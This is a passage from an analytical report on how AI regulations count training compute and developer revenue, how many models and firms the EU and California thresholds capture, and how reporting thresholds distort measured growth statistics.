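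The guidelines exclude the larger model's training compute from the total for a model distilled from it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, nevertheless concludes that the larger model's compute counts toward its distilled versions. This reading may come from another part of the guidelines, where the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model and mentions distillation in that context. If a provider distills a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP into four small ones, the Commission might therefore receive one notification for the whole family. If the small models count separately, each one may be far below the threshold, but the number of models in the EU rises from one to five.

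Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies further with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and merges them. Counting the base once, as Erben and colleagues suggest, gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the full compute behind each copy gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines require developers to count the compute behind the combined parameters but do not specify whether to count a shared base once or twice. For models combined into a mixture-of-experts design, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, so a model built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would still count as 10^25 FLOP. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute.

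### One model under different conventions

A developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to improve the model, with 10^24 going to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generating private, reusable synthetic data for the fine-tuning.

| Convention | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| All later training, without synthetic data | 9 × 10^24 | No |
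| All later training, with private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first row uses the convention that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the second follows the Joint Research Centre study, and the third applies the Commission's current rule, under which the developer must notify the Commission. If the Commission adopted either of the other two, this model and others like it would no longer be counted.

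### When another firm modifies the model

If a model's original provider continues training it, the Commission adds the new compute to the old. Another firm that continues training the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

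In the example above, a third of the original 8 × 10^24 FLOP is about 2.7 × 10^24. A firm that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP therefore becomes a provider. The guidelines require it to count the compute used to train any existing parameters it builds on, so its total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. A firm that adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP brings the model's total to 1.05 × 10^25 but does not become a provider. The original provider did not carry out this additional training, so a model above the threshold could exist without anyone having to report it.

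Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a firm modifying a model does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm becomes a provider when its modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the cutoff is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

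This fallback lowers the threshold for the base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 80. For a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold falls by a factor of 20. The number of providers in the EU therefore depends partly on how much the original developers disclose. If several large developers stopped publishing their compute, more of the firms that adapt their models could become providers without doing any more training. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third level for now, but the fallback levels are much easier to reach, especially for models without systemic risk.

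### Gross revenue and affiliates

Companies already keep accounts of their revenue, but the amount they record can depend on the accounting method. California's SB 53 applies a $500 million threshold to the "annual gross revenues" of a developer and its affiliates, but does not define gross revenues. Suppose customers pay $600 million for access to a laboratory's model through a cloud company, which keeps 20% as its fee. The laboratory could record $600 million in revenue and the fee as a cost, or it could record only the $480 million it receives. Only the first method would put it above the threshold.

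The bill bases affiliation on control but does not define control. Large technology companies often hold minority stakes in AI laboratories, so the definition affects which laboratories are covered. If a company with $50 billion in revenue owns 45% of a laboratory that earns $100 million, the laboratory is a large frontier developer only if that stake amounts to control. The bill also does not specify whether sales between affiliates count toward the group's revenue. If a subsidiary sells $300 million of computing power to its parent, that sum could be added to the group's total even though no money came from outside.

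Counting only AI revenue would exclude unrelated businesses, but somebody would have to decide what counts as AI revenue. A software company with $40 billion in sales might add an AI assistant to its existing products without charging extra. If it attributes 1% of its sales to the assistant, it has $400 million in AI revenue, and if it attributes 2%, it has $800 million. Changing the percentage could move the company across a $500 million threshold in either direction while its total revenue stayed the same. Total revenue is therefore the safer measure for a consistent data series, even though it reveals less about AI.

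### The delay for fast-growing firms

Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing firm becomes a large frontier developer only after a delay. Suppose an independent laboratory trains a frontier model in 2026 and sells access to it from January 1, 2027, earning $50 million a month. Its revenue passes $500 million in November 2027 and reaches $600 million by the end of the year. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, a year after sales began.

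If the same laboratory starts selling on March 1, 2027, it earns exactly $500 million that year. The law requires more than $500 million, so the firm does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2029. The two-month delay in sales postpones its entry by a year. Likewise, a firm whose revenue collapses in January remains a large frontier developer through December.

The number of large frontier developers in 2028 therefore reflects 2027 revenues, so it should be compared with training runs or investment from 2027.

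### Fixed dollar amounts over time

SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue today would cross it in the eighth year if its prices rose at the same rate, even if it sold the same amount every year.

Over the next few years, inflation is likely to matter much less than the growth of the AI market in bringing developers over the revenue threshold. A developer with $100 million in revenue whose sales grow 50% a year crosses the threshold in the fourth year, with $506 million. Adding 3% annual inflation raises that figure to about $570 million, but the developer still crosses in the same year.

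### Reviews of the counting rules

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The last aim favors hardware-based estimates, because cloud companies can confirm chip-hours. The legislature would have to adopt any changes.

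The Commission has set no fixed dates for reviewing its guidelines, but it expects the list of excluded computation to change as technology evolves. In their notifications, providers must report estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how they arrived at the estimate. If the descriptions are detailed enough, the Commission could recalculate some old figures after a rule change. It would have no such records for models that providers had judged to be below the threshold under the old rules.

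## How many models and developers each threshold captures

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a count of the models or developers above its threshold, and nearly every available figure comes from Epoch AI's database. Based on that database, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers hundreds of models from about 20 countries, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers a few dozen models from 12 developers. Public estimates suggest that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a handful of models from two to four US companies.

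### Epoch AI's database and its own thresholds

Epoch AI finds new models for its database through a weekly automated web search and by following papers, press releases and news. According to its *Data on AI Models* page, staff generally aim to add major models within two weeks of release. Three of the tests that can make a model notable have numerical cutoffs: more than 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, and a training cost above $1 million.

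Large models pass these tests more easily. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, so a training run would pass $1 million at about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any publicly known model above 10^25 FLOP should therefore be notable for its cost alone, whereas a model of 10^23 FLOP needs users, citations or a record score. This helps explain why fewer than half of the known models above 10^23 FLOP were notable in May 2025. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, and it warns that at thresholds this far below the largest runs, there could easily be four times as many published models as projected.

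Only two models exceeded the 10^23 FLOP threshold for "large-scale" models in 2020, but developers released over 40 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. By September 2025, US developers had trained more than half of all known large-scale models and Chinese developers a quarter. EU developers had trained 45 and UK developers 41. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses the same records, listed 20 countries and territories in August 2026. It counts a model once for each country where its authors work, so the national figures can add up to more than the world total.

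The compute rank a model needs for the "frontier" label has changed. In January 2025, a model qualified if its training compute was among the five largest at the time of its release. By September 2025 the rule was the ten largest, and it was still ten in July 2026. The October 2026 page says five again, possibly because old text was restored by mistake. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not resolve the discrepancy, because its only entry on the label, from May 2025, records that the criterion "was clarified". The number of frontier models in an early 2025 download may therefore be based on a different rule from the number in a later one.

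### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

When a developer discloses enough information, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the hardware or the model's design. For many leading commercial models, it has to infer compute from scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, which are sets of exam questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed compute from the model's score, and takes the median of the estimates from all benchmarks.

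Because algorithms improve, a curve based on old models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. The staff reduce this error by using only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

The method was tested by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

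The method fails for reasoning models, which do extra computation while they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. For these models, Epoch AI relies on the developer's hardware and the abilities of the underlying model they were probably built on. It judges video models by comparing them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo as above 10^25 FLOP because their output was better than Movie Gen's and their developers had more computing power.

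### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's latest count is 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it considers unlikely to exceed that threshold but cannot rule out. The page still showed these figures in late November 2026, but the newest models listed date from mid-2025, so the count is nearly a year and a half old. Epoch AI's earlier counts were 4 at the end of 2023, 24 at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025.

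Epoch AI rates the estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. Eight of those ten have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models, but none of the nine high-precision estimates is for one of their models. Using only the high-precision estimates would exclude the three developers with the most models but include Inflection, a much smaller company that announced its compute in a blog post.

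Many models are also close to the threshold. Of the 25 numerical estimates, 12 are no higher than 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The benchmark method puts both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it overestimated them by its average error, both were trained with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and do not belong on the list. Inflection-2 is recorded at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which qualifies it for Epoch AI's list of models with "at least" 10^25 FLOP but may not meet the AI Act's threshold, which a model must exceed. If all 22 uncertain models were above the threshold, the total would rise by two thirds to 55.

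The count also depends on what is treated as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count different releases built on the same model separately, but its list includes both o1 and o3, which probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts one pre-training run three times, while under the European Commission's guidelines all three would be one model.

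### Which developers remain at each threshold

The 33 models come from 12 developers. Seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), and the other two are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Raising the threshold from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP reduces the number of countries in the data from about 20 to four.

Only two developers, both American, have a model with a numerical estimate above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. xAI's Grok-3 is clearly above it at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below the threshold.

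| Threshold | Models in public data | Developers | Developers probably above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 (May 2025) | No published count; 20 countries and territories (August 2026) | Unknown |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and up to 22 more (mid-2025) | 12: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 9: all except Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu AI |
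| 10^26 FLOP, numerical estimates on the same list | 2 (mid-2025) | 2: Anthropic, xAI | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP, including later and informal estimates | 6 or 7 (2026) | 3 or 4: Anthropic, Google, xAI, possibly OpenAI | 3 or 4 |

The last column is approximate because several of these companies are private and publish little financial information. Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Meta and Nvidia pass the revenue test through their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic each had billions of dollars in revenue in 2025, and xAI merged with the social network X that year.

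A revenue test would remove about a quarter of the developers at 10^25 FLOP but none of the known ones at 10^26, the level that California, New York and Illinois chose. California raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The increase probably made little difference to which known developers had the heavier duties, but it will matter more once chips are cheap enough for smaller firms to reach 10^26 FLOP.

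Published sources conflict on which developers have trained models above 10^26 FLOP. *SB 53 FAQs*, a forum post about the version of the bill with the $100 million test, names xAI and OpenAI as the only developers known to have met both that test and the compute threshold. Epoch AI's list also has two developers with numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, but they are xAI and Anthropic. Epoch's highest estimate for an OpenAI model is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, for GPT-4.5.

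Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that about five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft, fall under the law, but also that no current model meets the compute threshold. The law applies to developers that have trained a frontier model or started to, so both statements could be true only if those companies had begun training larger models. Grok-3 meets the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, which contradicts the second statement. The list doesn't confirm the first statement for Meta or Microsoft, because Meta's largest model on it is below the threshold, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Microsoft has no models on it.

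The table's last row relies on weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used roughly 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by that range gives 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and says that these probably include Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. None of these figures comes from the developers.

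OpenAI has enough hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. If each H100 equivalent achieved 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the whole 2025 fleet could complete such a run in about 41 hours. OpenAI also needs its chips to serve about a billion users and run experiments, so this shows only that a run of that size was feasible.

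### Two forecasts from 2025

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, April 2025) starts from the total compute available for AI, which grows by a factor of 4.1 a year in the median case. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 from a detailed analysis of chip supply and spending and 6.3 from past growth in the training compute of notable models. Kumar and Manning give the first estimate three times as much weight and describe this choice as subjective.

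They then assume that developers use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running models for users.

Kumar and Manning next divide training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 90% of the training compute in the data, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. That was enough for two models as large as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth of its size, and the database contains 11 models in this range. Kumar and Manning assume that later years follow a similar pattern. They vary the share that goes to the largest model between 5% and 50%, fill each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

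The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The first two columns are running totals, and the third counts only that year's new models.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
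| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

These figures are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. For example, some of the models will never be on sale in the EU, and companies that modify other firms' models could add to the number.

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later. It first projected the compute used in the largest training run, based on spending on hardware, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of training. In the median scenario, that compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, and the cluster used for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI then projected the number of notable models each year and drew each model's training compute, as a share of the largest run's, from the historical distribution.

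The median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off at $30 billion for one cluster, gives about 10 models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive scenario, in which the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models are close to the largest in 2030, gives about 80 and 528.

The two forecasts have similar medians, 24 and 30, for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Both use Epoch AI's notable models dataset and share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used independent data.

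The two forecasts also differ on how many new models will be within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning expect 14 in 2025 and hardly any change afterwards. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 in 2030 after growth of 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2025. For a regulator planning a frontier-relative threshold, the first forecast implies about twice the 2025 workload of the second, and the two differ on whether that workload will grow.

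### How well the forecasts have held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023 by comparing its results with the recorded number of models above three fixed thresholds and within three distances of the largest model. In all 24 comparisons, the recorded number was inside the 90% interval.

The test was easy to pass, though they regard the result as considerable evidence for the forecast. They had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so it was reproducing numbers used to fit it. Some intervals were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, when the recorded number was 54. If the 90% intervals were the right width and the comparisons were independent, about two of the 24 recorded numbers should have fallen outside them.

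The year 2024 is a better test because the method was not fitted to that year. It estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, the method took the size of the year's largest model from the recorded figure for GPT-4o, so the test did not cover one of the most uncertain inputs.

Epoch AI checked the inputs to its forecast against predictions from 13 staff members, whose averages for 2027 and 2028 were close to the chosen trends. It also added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so it lowered the investment it assumed in both.

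The public data allow only a rough comparison for late 2026. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP had reached 33 by mid-2025, just above the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year. It had grown by about two models a month in 2024 and about 1.5 a month in the first half of 2025. If either pace continued, the total would be between 60 and 69 at the end of 2026, inside the forecast interval but below the median of 77.

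Six or seven models have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP, a count well below both median forecasts and below 12, the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval. Some of the gap must come from missing data, since most developers no longer disclose enough for an estimate and nobody has systematically searched for models at this level. There may also be fewer very large runs than in either forecast.

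Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the second explanation. It reports that the large companies spent much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long, expensive runs. xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If developers can make more progress with experiments and later training than with a larger first run, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP could stay low for a while even as total compute grows quickly.

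The forecasts for the very largest models look more accurate. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would put one or two models above that threshold.

### Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is predictable. A developer that plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP knows the run will stay below the EU's threshold, whatever its competitors do. A fixed threshold also suits a regulator who thinks danger depends on what a model can do. If a model of 10^25 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after another company trains a model ten times larger.

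Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises the main objection, that more and more models could cross California's threshold over time. Kumar and Manning write that governments can respond either by hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or by excluding some models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors excluding some models and says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems.

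A frontier-relative threshold rises as the largest training run grows, without a new decision. If Kumar and Manning are right, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run's compute would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, which a small office could handle. It would also keep attention on the newest models, whose abilities people understand least.

Their method predicts a steady number of models within a factor of ten of the largest because total compute cancels out of the calculation. In a typical simulation, the largest model takes about 16% of the year's training compute. That model and all others within a factor of ten of it take about 90%, or 5.6 times as much as the largest alone. If the average model in this group uses 40% as much compute as the largest, the group has about 14 models, whether total compute doubles or grows tenfold.

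The actual counts have been less steady. The database has 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, when the largest model was no bigger than in 2023, Kumar and Manning's method gives 31. A frontier-relative threshold stops rising when the largest runs stop growing, and competitors' models then catch up and cross it. The regulator's workload could therefore double in a year when nobody trained a model larger than all previous ones.

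A single large run can have the opposite effect. Before February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of one tenth of that would have been 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3 that month, the threshold would have jumped to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been above the old threshold but below the new one. Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold at the start of each quarter, which would have kept the old level in force until the end of March. Developers would at least know the threshold for the current quarter, although a training run can last longer than that.

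Setting the threshold at one-tenth of the largest run also requires knowing that run's compute. With Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the threshold in 2026 would be 5 × 10^25, and six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on the mid-2025 list would meet it. With the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^26, and only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would meet it. A regulator would need to get the figure from the developer of the largest run, and every other developer's duties would depend on it. If the figure were confidential, publishing the threshold would reveal it.

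Rank rules such as Epoch AI's "frontier" label, which covers models in the top ten by training compute at release, capture many new models when the largest runs grow quickly. When growth stalls, fewer new models displace those already in the top ten, whereas a rule based on one tenth of the largest run captures more.

A regulator could also combine the two approaches by raising a fixed threshold on a published schedule. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. On these forecasts, raising the threshold tenfold every two years would keep the total at about 25. Developers could plan years ahead, and nobody would need to know the size of the largest training run. However, the shortage of known models above 10^26 FLOP suggests that growth might have slowed. If it has, a schedule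 set in 2025 would soon leave the regulator with almost no models to supervise.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects both kinds of threshold because they apply to models, and proposes regulating companies instead. It argues that thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would have missed those models, and that a "model" may stop being a distinct object if developers update their systems continually. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, which could exempt small firms that lack the staff to comply.

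The EU has partly addressed this objection by counting reinforcement learning toward its 10^25 threshold. Continual updating would be harder to handle, and a duty on the company has a clear advantage there. But a count of companies is of little statistical use at the highest level. With two to four known developers above 10^26 FLOP, a single entry or exit would change the total by a quarter to a half.

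## How a threshold distorts measured growth

A reporting threshold distorts measured growth even if it never moves. When training runs get larger across the whole field, the average reported model grows more slowly than the average model, and the number of reports grows faster than the number of models. Moving the threshold adds a second distortion, which can be several times as large as the real change.

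### Truncation and censoring

Truncated data omit every case beyond a cut-off, so the analyst doesn't know how many there are. A regulator that learns only of models above 10^25 FLOP has truncated data. With censored data, the analyst knows how many cases lie beyond the cut-off but not their exact values. The regulator's data would be censored if developers also had to file a notice for each smaller model, stating only that its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

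*Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of William Greene's textbook *Econometric Analysis*, gives an example of how useful such a count can be. In 1987 the New York Post reported that the typical "upper affluent American" made $142,000 a year, based on a survey of households with incomes of at least $100,000. That average alone tells a reader almost nothing about households in general, but the article added that only 2% of households were in this group. Greene assumes that incomes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Only one such distribution has 2% of households above $100,000 and an average of $142,000 among them. Its average for all households is $25,554, close to the official figure of about $25,000.

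### How a cut-off changes the average

Analysts usually work with the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that 10^25 FLOP becomes 25 and an increase of 1 is one order of magnitude. If these logarithms follow a normal distribution, the average for the models above a threshold is:

observed mean = m + s × L(a), where a = (c − m) / s

Here m is the true mean of all models, including those below the threshold. The standard deviation, s, measures how widely the models are spread, and about two thirds of them lie within one s of the mean. The threshold is c, also as a logarithm, and a is the distance from the true mean up to the threshold, in standard deviations. L(a), known as the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the standard normal curve at a, divided by the share of the curve's area above a:

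L(a) = [e^(−a²/2) / √(2π)] / (share above a)

L(a) is always positive, so the observed mean is always higher than the true mean. L(a) shrinks as the true mean rises toward the threshold, so the observed mean grows more slowly than the true mean. Models already above the threshold get larger, but others only just cross it and join the bottom of the reported group, which holds down the group's average.

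Greene's chapter gives the exact size of this effect. When the true mean rises by a small amount, the observed mean rises by only a fraction of it:

fraction = 1 − L(a) × (L(a) − a)

The fraction of growth in average model size that appears in the reported data is always between 0 and 1. It is 0.89 when the threshold is two standard deviations below the true mean, because almost every model is in the data. It is 0.20 when the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and 0.11 when it is two above. Data collected under a rule that covers only the very largest models therefore misses most of the growth in average size.

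### An invented example

Suppose developers train 100 models a year, and the base-10 logarithms of their compute follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The true mean rises from 24.0 in the first year to 24.6 in the second, so the typical model's compute grows fourfold. The table compares what the regulator would see in the second year with and without a change of threshold. All figures are invented, and the model counts are averages, so they include fractions.

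| | Year 1, threshold 10^25 | Year 2, threshold still 10^25 | Year 2, threshold raised to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 24.0 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| a | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| L(a) | 1.53 | 1.07 | 1.85 |
| Observed mean | 25.53 | 25.67 | 26.45 |
| Apparent growth in compute since year 1 | | 1.4-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Models reported | 15.9 | 34.5 | 8.1 |

If the threshold stays the same, reported models appear to grow 1.4-fold when models actually grow fourfold. The number of reports more than doubles, even though developers train 100 models in both years.

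If the regulator raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the average reported model becomes 8.5 times as large and the number of reports falls by half. Growth among models above the old threshold accounts for only 0.14 orders of magnitude of that 8.5-fold (0.93 orders of magnitude) increase. The rule change causes the other 0.79, a sixfold increase.

Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. At 10^24 FLOP in the second year, the regulator would receive 72.6 reports, and the average reported model would be about a third as large as in the year before.

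Using the median instead of the mean would not help. The median limits the effect of a few extreme values, but here a whole part of the distribution is missing. With an unchanged threshold, the median of the reported models also grows only 1.4-fold.

The growth of a count also depends on the threshold. From the first year to the second, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows 2.2-fold, while the number above 10^26 grows 3.5-fold, from 2.3 to 8.1. Both counts describe the same 100 models, and the largest have not grown faster than the rest. The growth rates differ because a normal curve falls so steeply at its upper end that a small shift multiplies the number of cases there. Forecasts of model numbers also show faster growth above 10^26 FLOP than above 10^25, so a growth rate for a count means little unless the threshold is given.

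### Selection through revenue

A revenue threshold can distort compute figures without mentioning compute, because firms with high revenue tend to train larger models. If the logarithms of revenue and compute are jointly normal and only firms above some revenue level report, their average compute exceeds the average for all firms by:

shift = r × s × L(a)

In this formula, a is the distance from average revenue to the revenue threshold, in standard deviations of revenue, and s is still the standard deviation of compute. The correlation between revenue and compute, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

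If r is 0.5, s is 1 and only the top tenth of firms by revenue report, then L(a) is 1.755 and the shift is 0.5 × 1 × 1.755, or about 0.88 orders of magnitude. So the average reporting firm uses about 7.5 times as much compute as the average firm.

The distortion from a revenue threshold is harder to notice than that from a compute threshold, which leaves a sharp lower edge in the data. A revenue threshold lets in small models from high-revenue firms and leaves out some large models from low-revenue firms, so the reported figures can look complete.

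A fixed revenue threshold also becomes easier to pass as the industry grows. If the share of firms above it rises from a tenth to a fifth, L(a) falls to 1.40 and the shift falls to 0.70. If average compute grew fourfold over the same period, the reported average would grow only 2.6-fold. Because the rule itself would not have changed, the statistics would carry no note to warn readers.

The correlation can also change. Investors might fund more laboratories that train very large models before they have a product to sell. If this lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, average compute among the top tenth of firms would fall by more than half relative to the average for all firms.

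For now, this distortion is probably small in the three US states with a revenue threshold, because the revenue test does not appear to exclude any known developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Statistics that survive a change of threshold

The threshold does not affect the measured size of the largest training run, provided that the run exceeds the threshold and its developer reports it. In the invented example, the largest of the 100 models averages about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year and 1.3 × 10^27 in the second. This gives the correct growth rate, fourfold, whether the threshold in the second year is 10^25 or 10^26.

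The average of the few largest runs is equally safe as long as all of them stay above the threshold, which the regulator can check by counting reports. If every model above the threshold is reported and there are at least five reports, the five largest reported models are the five largest in existence. In the example, the regulator has about 16 reports in the first year and, after raising the threshold, about eight in the second, so it can compare the top five across the two years but not the top ten.

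These statistics are less precise because a single run can be unusually large or small. In the example, the largest run of the second year would be smaller than the largest of the first about 15% of the time, even though the field grew fourfold. Averaging the five largest runs or fitting a trend over several years reduces this noise.

Statistics on the largest runs measure growth only at the top of the distribution, so they cannot show whether ordinary developers are catching up or falling behind. They can also rise when the distribution has not changed. If the number of models doubled from 100 to 200, the largest would be about 1.7 times as large on average, because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum.

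A revenue threshold can make even these statistics unreliable, because the largest training run may belong to a laboratory without revenue. The statistics cannot be calculated from California's transparency reports, which do not have to state training compute.

### Correcting for the missing models

Statisticians can also try to estimate growth in the full population from truncated data. Ordinary regression, which fits a straight line through the reported values, usually underestimates this growth because newly included models keep lowering the average. Truncated regression accounts for the threshold. It finds the combination of starting level, growth rate and spread that makes the reported values most likely, given that only values above the threshold could appear.

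This method can handle a change of threshold, because the analyst can enter a different cut-off for each year, but it works poorly when there are few reports. Suppose the statistician in the invented example already knows that the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1. With about 16 reports in the first year and eight in the second, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for growth from roughly a thirtyfold fall to a 450-fold rise.

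One-line notices for the smaller models would narrow this interval to between 1.4-fold and 11-fold growth. The statistician would then know that 84 models were below the threshold in the first year and 92 in the second, which reveals far more about the average than the exact sizes of the few reported models. A law would need some lower limit for such notices, since people train so many tiny models, but it would not have to require compute figures below the main threshold.

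The correction also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and Kumar and Manning found it unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits training compute. The choice matters most for unreported models below the threshold. One alternative to a normal distribution of log compute is a power law, under which the number of models above a given size falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in that size. The table compares the normal distribution from the first year of the example with a power law that has the same number of models above 10^25 FLOP and the same average among them.

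| Models above | Normal distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 84 | about 700 |

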